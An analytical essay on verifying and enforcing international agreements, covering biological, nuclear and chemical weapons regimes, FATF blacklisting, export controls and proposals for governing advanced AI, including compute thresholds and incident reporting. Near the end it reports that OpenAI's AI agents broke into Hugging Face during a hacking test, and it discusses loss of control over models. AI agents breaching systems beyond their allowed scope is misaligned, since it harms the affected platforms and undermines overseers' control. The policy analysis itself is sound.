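The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, set no numerical limits on stocks and created no inspectorate. It bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so whether a stock is legal depends on what its owner intends to do with it. Harris explains in *Dual-Use Threats* that a numerical limit would have been of little use because a small seed stock of bacteria can quickly grow into a large one.

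The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme into the largest in the world. According to Harris, about 65,000 people worked on it at its peak, in dozens of facilities. Its civilian branch, Biopreparat, ran institutes that appeared to be developing medicines and other civilian products, but their main task was to study human diseases as weapons. Its scientists tried to produce germs that antibiotics and vaccines could not stop.

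Outsiders knew many of these places as ordinary research institutes. The Soviet Union had lied more often about what they did than about whether they existed.

Western governments had reason to suspect the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention long before they had proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Under the convention, the next step would have been a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

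Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, left for the United States in 1992. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that year that the programme had existed.

Some evidence suggests that inspectors could have helped. In January 1991, after Pasechnik's defection, British and American specialists toured four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts had time to clean up beforehand, but the visitors still saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, such as large chambers for testing germs in aerosols. A standing inspectorate might have raised the same doubts years earlier. But these visitors knew from a defector where to go and what to ask. Inspectors would also have needed access to military laboratories,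 which the Soviet Union refused even after Cold War tensions had begun to ease.

### Annual reports and the rejected protocol

In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Wasil and colleagues write that members are "required" to submit them, but the duty is political and members face no penalty for ignoring it. For more than thirty years, fewer than half of the members reported in a typical year. The share reached half in the early 2020s and has stayed somewhat above it since.

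Having more states submit reports would not by itself make the reports accurate, because nobody is responsible for checking them. The Soviet Union took part from the start, in 1987, while Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program, was still operating.

In the 1990s, members tried to add a system of checks. VEREX, a group of experts set up in 1991, only studied which measures might be technically possible. Harris recounts that a separate body, the Ad Hoc Group, began negotiating a legally binding protocol under a mandate agreed in 1994, though Wasil and colleagues attribute the resulting draft to VEREX. The European Union and others wanted declarations and on-site inspections, China pressed for technical assistance and an end to export controls, and Russia tried to narrow what the convention prohibited.

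The protocol would have used something close to reporting thresholds. Countries would have had to declare facilities that met certain criteria, such as the most secure laboratories and some vaccine plants, and inspectors would have visited some of them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, objected that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", meaning laboratories that didn't meet the criteria.

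Mahley's objection was fair, since a few small fermenters can be enough for a weapon. But it was more an argument against relying on the protocol alone than against having it. The United States also had other motives. Harris reports that government departments wanted to shield biodefence work and the drug industry from inspection, and that officials in the new Bush administration disliked arms control in general.

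Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in December 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain how it would distinguish a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory.

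The working group held its ninth session in August 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members made progress on a proposed body to follow scientific advances but still disagreed sharply about controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. The group had five negotiating days left to make recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification. A review conference will consider the results in 2027.

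### How Iraq hid a bomb programme from the IAEA

Iraq was a member of the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections. Its declared nuclear material was at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors went there about twice a year in the 1980s and each time found the material where it should be. Meanwhile, several thousand Iraqis were working on a bomb, some of them in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit.

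Iraq enriched uranium mainly with calutrons, machines with huge magnets that the United States had built for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned as inefficient. Foreign intelligence agencies and export officials were looking mostly for centrifuge parts. Iraq also extracted some of the uranium from its own phosphate ore, a stage that safeguards at the time hardly covered.

The IAEA's system was designed to catch a state that removed material from its declared stock. An inspector checking whether 25 kg of uranium is missing from the accounts will find nothing wrong if the uranium was never declared. The agency had the right to request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had never done so to look for a secret site, and it had no intelligence service to suggest where to look.

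Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. As a condition of the ceasefire, the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and a defector and foreign governments told them where to look. In June, inspectors photographed trucks leaving a military base with parts for calutrons, which enrich uranium, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme the following month.

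Iraq had also prepared to cheat at a declared site. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its research reactors' fuel, which held roughly enough for one bomb. Its engineers hoped to do much of the work between two inspections. Bombing stopped the project before they had extracted any uranium. More frequent inspections would have been a good defence against this plan, but would not have revealed the calutrons.

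Iraq hid the programme while already under inspection by a central agency, which suggests that creating such an agency is not enough. The inspectors of 1991 worked for the same agency as those of 1990, but they had much better information and could enter any building. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 might have done better still, because it would have run the uranium extraction itself and could have noticed missing uranium before it reached a secret plant.

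### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's members responded in 1997 by approving a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. It changed what states have to declare and where inspectors may go:

- States report uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and other equipment, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material.
- They describe every building on a nuclear site, so a secret workshop next to a declared reactor is a violation in itself.
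- Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site.
- They can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to remove completely.

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors much more information to compare. If one country reports that it sold special steel to another, and the buyer has declared no plant that could use it, inspectors can ask the buyer what the steel is for. The protocol still doesn't allow them to search wherever they like, and a state can refuse to join. It is in force in more than 140 states, but not in Iran, which applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021.

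Wasil and colleagues use Iran rather than Iraq as their example of nuclear cheating. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed an unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Wasil and colleagues write that the group exposed the Amad Plan, Iran's weapons project, that year, but evidence about the plan emerged later.

A state can keep a plant secret without breaking an agreement if the reporting deadline is late enough. Iran may have done this at Natanz. Under the older rules it followed, a state had to give the IAEA a plant's design only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. In 1992 the IAEA asked states to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them, but Iran did not accept this until 2003. Inspectors then found clear violations, including Iran's failure to report uranium it had imported in 1991.

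### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under Russian and American pressure and to avoid air strikes, a month after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, verified that all of these were destroyed.

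Syria's declaration misrepresented some sites and left out others. For example, Syria said it had never used one of its declared production facilities to make weapons, but in 2020 the OPCW concluded that nerve agents had been made or loaded into weapons there. Syria declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have had some part in the programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

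From 2014, a special team of inspectors checked Syria's declaration against samples, documents and interviews, and Syria kept changing its account when they found gaps. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, counts 20 amendments to the declaration by October 2024. The team raised 26 issues, of which 19 were still open in May 2026, and they involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. The OPCW therefore knew that weapons might be missing, but not where they were.

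Governments were also slow to use the powers they had. Any member of the treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Wasil and colleagues list this among the powers that made inspection regimes effective, but no member used it in the treaty's first 25 years. Many governments had doubts about requesting one during Syria's civil war, when inspectors could come under fire and the authorities could move weapons before they arrived.

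Syria used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. The United States responded with air strikes both times (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. The members imposed this penalty themselves, although Wasil and colleagues, who also describe the suspension, state that the OPCW can only report violations to the Security Council. The suspension did not make Bashar al-Assad's government reveal the missing weapons.

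Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government gave the inspectors access. By June 2026 it had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to its UN ambassador, whom Flatoff quotes. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed that the old government had "unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" his staff, as Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports.

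By August, the inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the undeclared stock, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Members had restored Syria's voting rights in July. The Syrian case is not closed, but Wasil and colleagues' 2024 description of it as largely unresolved is now out of date.

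Even a willing government can't easily reconstruct a secret programme. In January 2026 the Syrian army was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Israeli air strikes hit known weapons sites after Assad's fall. Inspectors had to leave the country for several weeks in the spring because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he does not expect his country's declaration will ever be completely accurate.

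The inspectorate nevertheless made a large difference in Syria. Without it, other governments would have had no trusted way to confirm that the declared 1,300 tonnes were gone, and might not have learned for years that the declaration was incomplete. More inspectors would have added little before 2024, because the government holding the missing weapons was prepared to lie and Russia protected it in the Security Council.

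### Finding a site that nobody has declared

Secret sites are hard for inspectors to find. Suppose a country has hidden a weapons plant among 10,000 industrial buildings, and inspectors can visit 20 buildings a year. If they choose at random, they have a 0.2% chance of visiting the plant in a given year. Doubling the number of inspectors would raise that chance to 0.4%. A tip that narrows the list to 100 buildings would raise it to 20% with no extra staff.

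The decisive tips have usually come from people other than the inspectors. Defectors exposed the Soviet Biopreparat program and helped expose Iraq's calutrons, an opposition group revealed Iran's Natanz site, and a new government led inspectors to Syria's bombs. A regime is therefore more likely to detect violations if it has many independent observers. A treaty can help by protecting people who report violations and by letting inspectors use intelligence from member states.

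Trade records can also reveal secret work before anyone finds where it is being done. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, after months of questions about the missing amount, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk for military use. It still denied having put them into weapons, and admitted this only in August, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes. This success weakens the common view that biological programmes cannot be verified, although the inspectors had powers that an undefeated state would be unlikely to grant.

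Tips can be wrong, and the people who supply them may want a war or a change of government. Early in 2003 the United States argued that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors visited the suspected sites, found no evidence that it had, and showed that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were forged. The United States invaded anyway and found no active programme. A shared inspectorate can give all parties the same evidence about an accusation, but they still have to decide what to do with it.

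## Who punishes a violation when there is no central enforcer?

When an agreement has no central enforcer, the parties have to punish violations themselves or rely on others, such as banks and suppliers, to do it. Their options range from a private question to a military attack. Stronger responses are usually a greater burden on the states that carry them out, so each state has a reason to hope that another will act.

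### From questions to force

| Response | Who pays | Who may leave it to others |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Almost nobody | States that fear revealing how they learned of the problem |
| Publicity | The accuser, which may expose its sources or face retaliation | The violator's allies, and small states that depend on it |
| Matching steps, such as withholding data or rebuilding stocks | The state that takes them, and everyone if the agreement unravels | States that a stronger ally protects |
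| Loss of trade or supplies | Exporters and their customers, as well as the violator | States whose companies could take over the lost sales |
| Withdrawal | Every party that benefits from the agreement | States that want to keep the benefits while others confront the violator |
| Force | The attacker, and anyone whom retaliation harms | Almost every state |

Suppose a violation by Corland makes each of ten other states lose 3 points, and the states that impose an embargo to stop it would lose 12 points in total. The embargo is worthwhile for the group, which would gain 30 points and lose 12. But no state would impose it alone, because it would lose 12 points to gain 3. If all ten share the burden equally, each loses only 1.2. A state that keeps trading with Corland avoids that loss and still gains its 3 points if the embargo works without it. It may also pick up the customers that the others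 gave up, which makes the embargo less likely to work.

Matching steps largely avoid this problem, because a state that rebuilds its stocks also protects itself. But they make no sense when the danger is an accident. If a neighbour runs a careless virus laboratory, opening another one only adds to the risk.

### The Financial Action Task Force

Publicizing a violation is an easy punishment to impose, and it can become a severe one if private companies react. The best-known example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 governments created it in 1989, at first to fight the laundering of drug money. FATF has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. In 2022 it had 39 members and a staff of 65, and its nine regional offshoots extended its rules to more than 200 economies (Zerden 2022, *Demystifying the Financial Action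 Task Force*).

The political scientist Julia Morse explained FATF's listing procedure in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. Officials from member states grade a country's compliance with each rule. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing, but first has time to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF publishes its name. Most of these countries go on the "grey list", which means they have promised to fix the problems within an agreed time. A "black list" covers the worst cases, and FATF has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

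FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June 2026, including Monaco, Kuwait, Bulgaria and Yemen. Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina had just joined. Algeria and Namibia had left after completing their plans, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026).

Banks react when FATF grey-lists a country, although the listing does not oblige anyone to stop doing business there. Their own regulators punish them for failing to check risky customers, with fines of close to $2 billion in 2021. Banks have to decide which customers are risky, and a published list is easy to build into their calculations. People and companies in listed countries may face delays and higher charges, or lose their banking services. Local banks press their government to get the country off the list, which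 it can do only by meeting FATF's demands.

This arrangement spares governments much of the burden of punishment, because they do not have to announce an embargo or persuade other governments to join it. Banks and their customers bear that burden instead, and a bank that left enforcement to its competitors would risk a fine.

### Changed laws and uncertain effects on crime

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. The main figures, which Morse gave in her talk, compare countries that FATF listed from 2010 onwards with those it did not. In 2009, none of the countries it later listed had a strong law of this kind, compared with about 20% of those it never listed. Five years after listing, almost all the listed countries had one, while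 an unlisted country had only about a 25% chance of having one over a similar period. Countries that depended heavily on cross-border banking changed their laws fastest, as her explanation implies.

FATF listed the countries with the weakest rules and told them what to fix, so they had more to change and clearer instructions than the rest. But countries with weak rules might also have been slow to reform, and it is hard to explain why they overtook the others unless the list mattered. The fear of being listed may also have pushed some unlisted countries to reform faster, in which case the comparison understates the list's effect.

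It is less certain that banks punish listed countries as severely as governments expect. Morse estimated that listing reduced what a country's banks owed foreign lenders by about 14%, but only ten of the 47 listed countries had complete enough data for that calculation. With all 47 included, the estimated drop is about 2% and no longer statistically significant.

A newer Inter-American Development Bank study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), did find an effect. Looking closely at the dates when FATF published its lists, Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that grey-listing reduces inflows of bank money and other capital by 1.3% to 2.6% of a country's quarterly output. Only 40% to 70% of the loss reverses after the country leaves the list. If the true effect is small, governments may still change their laws because they expect a large one, but the threat would weaken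 once they realized this.

There is little evidence that the new laws have reduced crime. Morse said in a talk that terrorist attacks are fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law, but that she could not say the law was the cause. A government worried about terrorism may take many other measures at the same time as it passes the law. Money laundering is even harder to study, because nobody has good data on how much there is. Zerden points out that Morse's book does not test whether FATF's rules reduce illicit finance, and Lagarda and Verastegui say their results do not show such a reduction either.

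Countries can also pass laws and do little to enforce them. Morse said in her UCLA Burkle Center talk that nearly every country now has robust laws in this area. But in field experiments published in 2014 and 2015, Findley, Nielson and Sharman found that some banks would serve fictitious customers whose descriptions should have aroused suspicion. FATF now grades countries on both their laws and how well their systems work, though experts disagree about how to measure effectiveness. A country under pressure over dangerous pathogens could likewise copy a model law on laboratory safety and never inspect a laboratory.

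The punishment also falls unevenly. Some international banks have left small, poor countries where the business wasn't worth the risk, and for a time no foreign bank was willing to serve Vanuatu and Nauru. Banks can give up customers in Nauru much more easily than they can give up dollars. FATF has listed at least eighteen official US allies, so it is more than an American tool, but it has never listed the United States itself, where gaps in the rules on trusts and property have helped people hide money.

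### Trade bans under the Montreal Protocol

Governments can write trade restrictions into an agreement from the start. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required its members to cut their production and use of chemicals such as CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They later banned imports of certain products that contained CFCs. A country outside the treaty could avoid these restrictions by showing that it observed the same limits.

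These rules made membership more attractive as more countries joined the treaty. Suppose a country saves 10 points by staying out but loses 1 point for each trading partner that has joined. It will stay out when eight partners are members and join when eleven are. Members also had less reason than usual to leave enforcement to others, because the bans protected their own manufacturers from competitors who could still use cheap CFCs.

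Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Its bans on trade with non-members probably helped, particularly with exporters such as South Korea, but they were not the only reason. In 1990 the members set up a fund to help developing countries pay to comply, and China and India joined over the next two years. Industry also found affordable substitutes. Countries would have a stronger reason to stay out of an agreement on a technology with no substitute.

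Members treated violations by other members more gently. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours said they would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, but also offered money in return for a timetable and regular data. Russia stopped making CFCs in 2000.

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell without any trade sanctions. Publicity was enough in this case, partly because the offenders were small companies that the government had little reason to protect.

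### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

A few suppliers can punish a state by refusing to sell it what it needs. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Members agree on guidelines by consensus, but each government decides on its own export licences. Since 1992 the guidelines have barred most nuclear sales to any country outside the five recognized nuclear powers unless the IAEA inspects all of that country's nuclear activities.

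India refused such inspections, and by 2008 the restrictions had left it so short of uranium that it was running its reactors well below capacity. That September, after heavy pressure from the United States, the suppliers exempted India from the inspection rule. India promised to put its civilian reactors under safeguards, keep its military programme separate and continue its pause in nuclear testing, but it did not have to give up its weapons or join the NPT.

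Supporters of the exemption argued that it would bring more Indian reactors under inspection, and that India had been careful not to spread nuclear technology. Critics replied that it rewarded a country for staying outside the NPT, and warned that imported fuel for power stations would let India use more of its own uranium for bombs. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to object. Each could have blocked the decision, but only by defying Washington. Pakistan then asked for a similar exemption and did not get one, but China sold it two more reactors and said that an older agreement covered them.

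Suppliers also face practical difficulties. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009), a study of a similar club for conventional arms and dual-use goods, identifies three assumptions behind export controls: that governments know whom to deny, can control the transfer of a technology, and can define what they are controlling. Reactors meet the last two conditions quite well, but software is much easier to copy and harder to define. India's exemption shows that governments can stop denying a state for political reasons, even when it keeps the weapons that led them to deny it.

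### Managing compliance or punishing violations

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that punishment matters much less than people suppose. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests and usually intend to keep them. When they fall short, it is often because the text is ambiguous, they lack money or skill, or change takes time. The remedy is then to clarify the rules, share information, settle disputes and help struggling states. Sanctions are expensive, and governments rarely agree to impose them.

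George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply because they have promised very little. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If Corland makes 40 tonnes of a compound a year and promises not to exceed 45, it will comply without inspectors or penalties. If it promises to make only 10, it gives up 30 tonnes of sales and is strongly tempted to cheat. Deeper agreements therefore need stronger enforcement, because a larger gain from cheating makes cooperation harder to sustain, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

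A high rate of compliance is therefore not good evidence that punishment is unnecessary. We also need to know what states would have done without the agreement, which nobody can observe directly. Defenders of the managerial view can point out that shallow agreements sometimes deepen. The Montreal Protocol, for example, began by requiring a 50% cut in CFCs and later required a complete phase-out.

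The cases suggest that each side is right about a different kind of violation. Russia was willing to stop making CFCs but needed money and time, so help worked. Assad's government in Syria knew how to declare its chemical weapons but chose to hide some of them, so more advice would have achieved nothing. An agreement requiring rivals to give up a decisive military advantage would be very deep, and its members could not count on goodwill.

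### Certifying countries that regulate AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system for AI that borrows from FATF and from the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping. States would create an International AI Organization to certify countries whose laws and regulators met agreed minimum standards. National regulators would oversee individual companies, so a leading AI country could keep foreign inspectors away from its companies' secrets.

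Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries at any stage. They could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. A country would have to write these bans into its own laws to keep its certificate, which is meant to discourage members from leaving enforcement to others. In the ten-state example, a state could save 1.2 points by ignoring the embargo, but it would take part if ignoring it also meant losing 5 points of trade with the other nine. Trager and colleagues say states would then need to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

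The proposal would probably work best against a small country that wanted to attract careless AI companies. It seems much less likely to work against the United States or China, because cutting either off would cost the other members a great deal. The certifying body would face pressure to certify them whatever they did. It could also repeat FATF's weakness by rewarding good laws that nobody applied. And if most products eventually involve some AI, customs officers would have trouble telling which ones to stop.

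Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start the system and admit others later. They stress that the system depends on states first agreeing about the risks and minimum standards. They leave out military AI, where they expect progress to be slower, and argue that the serious dangers will probably appear first in civilian systems. That argument would offer little reassurance if a government took over a civilian project for military use.

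Trager is more doubtful about military limits in a later article, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024). He and his coauthors find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They think the only multilateral approach with a strong record is to stop a technology from spreading to more states and agree on norms for its use. This leaves the states that already have the technology free to keep improving it.

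### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled such a system might dominate the others, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Either way, its rivals would have a reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

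Hendrycks and his co-authors think large AI projects are easy to disrupt and very hard to protect, so a state that tried to seize a decisive lead should expect to fail. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, it already exists and needs no treaty. They reject a voluntary pause because they expect states to cheat unless others can verify compliance and threaten force.

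The threat of sabotage could work where ordinary penalties fail. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no later punishment could outweigh a prize of 40 points, but sabotage would stop the cheater from collecting the prize. Sabotage also needs only one willing enforcer. This solves the problem of each state leaving punishment to the others, but it creates a version of the unilateralist's curse, because the most alarmed state decides for everyone. The more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to attack a harmless project by mistake.

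High stakes make mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose a state expects to lose 100 points if its rival's project succeeds, and 10 points if it attacks the project and the rival retaliates. Attacking is worthwhile whenever the state thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the project is dangerous. If it attacks when the chance is just above 10%, about nine in ten of its attacks will hit harmless projects.

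It is also unclear which projects should provoke a response. AI improves gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion, and the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would respond, and to use inspections to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary service. They suggest that AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was complying, to protect its secrets. The scheme was meant to work without agreed thresholds and checks, but these problems suggest it would work much better with some of them.

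The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence would prevent a race but warns of military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hacking and other covert interference, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose building large data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. Their model is the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, but the United States left it in 2002.

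An attack may also fail to end the work. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had started running. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much more determined effort to build a bomb. After an attack, an AI developer could likewise spread its work over smaller, hidden sites, which would be harder for everyone to monitor.

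Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope fear of sabotage will push states to accept inspections and perhaps shared ways to switch off dangerous projects. A state that can check its rival's reports has less reason to attack on suspicion. But reports detailed enough to reassure a rival could also reveal which data centres to attack, so the states with the most to fear from sabotage may be the least willing to provide them.

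## Which thresholds are used for AI, and what do they miss?

Most laws on advanced AI single out models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers can calculate this number before training, but it has become a poor guide to what the finished model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested basing limits instead on how well a model predicts text. Twelve days later, its rival Anthropic published figures showing that such a limit could have stopped a weaker model and let a stronger one through.

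### Counting operations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training it predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each prediction leads to small changes in the parameters. For the standard design, the total number of operations is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6×10²⁴ operations. One with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would take 29 days to do that much work.

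Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but developers can measure and forecast it early. They recommend using it only as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look, much as DNA suppliers use sequence length.

### The legal thresholds

| Law | Operations | Main duties above that level | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
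|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks | "Without undue delay" |
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests | None |
| California's SB 53 (from 2026) | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework | 72 hours |

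None of these figures limits how large a model a company may train. The EU's figure is partly a reporting threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. The law then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", although the developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure as posing such a risk.

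President Biden's order of October 2023 was the closest to a pure reporting threshold. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, much as the chemical weapons treaty sets a lower threshold for more dangerous chemicals. It also required companies to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days at full capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left little time to learn how useful the reports were.

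The state laws add a second test based on revenue. California requires a published safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's law applies to developers of that size. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028.

### How a fixed number ages

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. This means that each year a developer needs only about a sixth as much compute to build an equally capable model. After *t* years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations takes

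10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

The model would take about 1.7×10²⁵ operations after one year and 3×10²⁴ after two, which is below even the European figure. The estimate is uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, the model would take just 1.1×10²⁵ operations after two years.

The cost falls as well. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁶ operations on the same chips would cost about $140 million, and 3×10²⁴ would cost about $4 million. Many companies with far less than $500 million in revenue could afford $4 million. A fixed threshold can still cover the largest models of the day, but it will miss smaller developers that reach the same capabilities a year or two later.

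By 2026, the 10²⁶-operation threshold was also missing some leading models. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discussed what developers should measure if they want to slow down together. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He also expected that a developer could stay at the forefront without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single training run.

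The word "most" allows exceptions, and a commenter on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded the figure. But the total includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic did not reach it by leaving work out. backslashN worried that this undermines international plans that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a dangerous model might come from a cluster too small to watch.

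Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The change would help, but with progress at sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction offsets only about 15 months of it.

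Revising the threshold regularly would work better than lowering it once. The European Commission can amend its own threshold, and from 2027 a California state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. Lowering a threshold also brings in more ordinary models, so a low one should trigger only light duties at first, with heavier duties only for models that look dangerous on closer inspection.

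### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Incident reporting uses a different kind of threshold, based on how serious an event is, and the law sets how many days a developer has to report it. In principle this covers harmful models of any size, but in practice the laws often combine the severity test with a size test.

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. Even a lower threshold might not have been enough, because SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation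 from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

The position in Europe was less clear. The AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, doubted that the rules covered the model OpenAI blamed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concluded that the incident was reportable but warned that future ones might not be.

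A voluntary EU code of practice gives developers two days to make a first report if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Short deadlines help other companies defend themselves against the same problem, but the first report comes only after the harm has happened.

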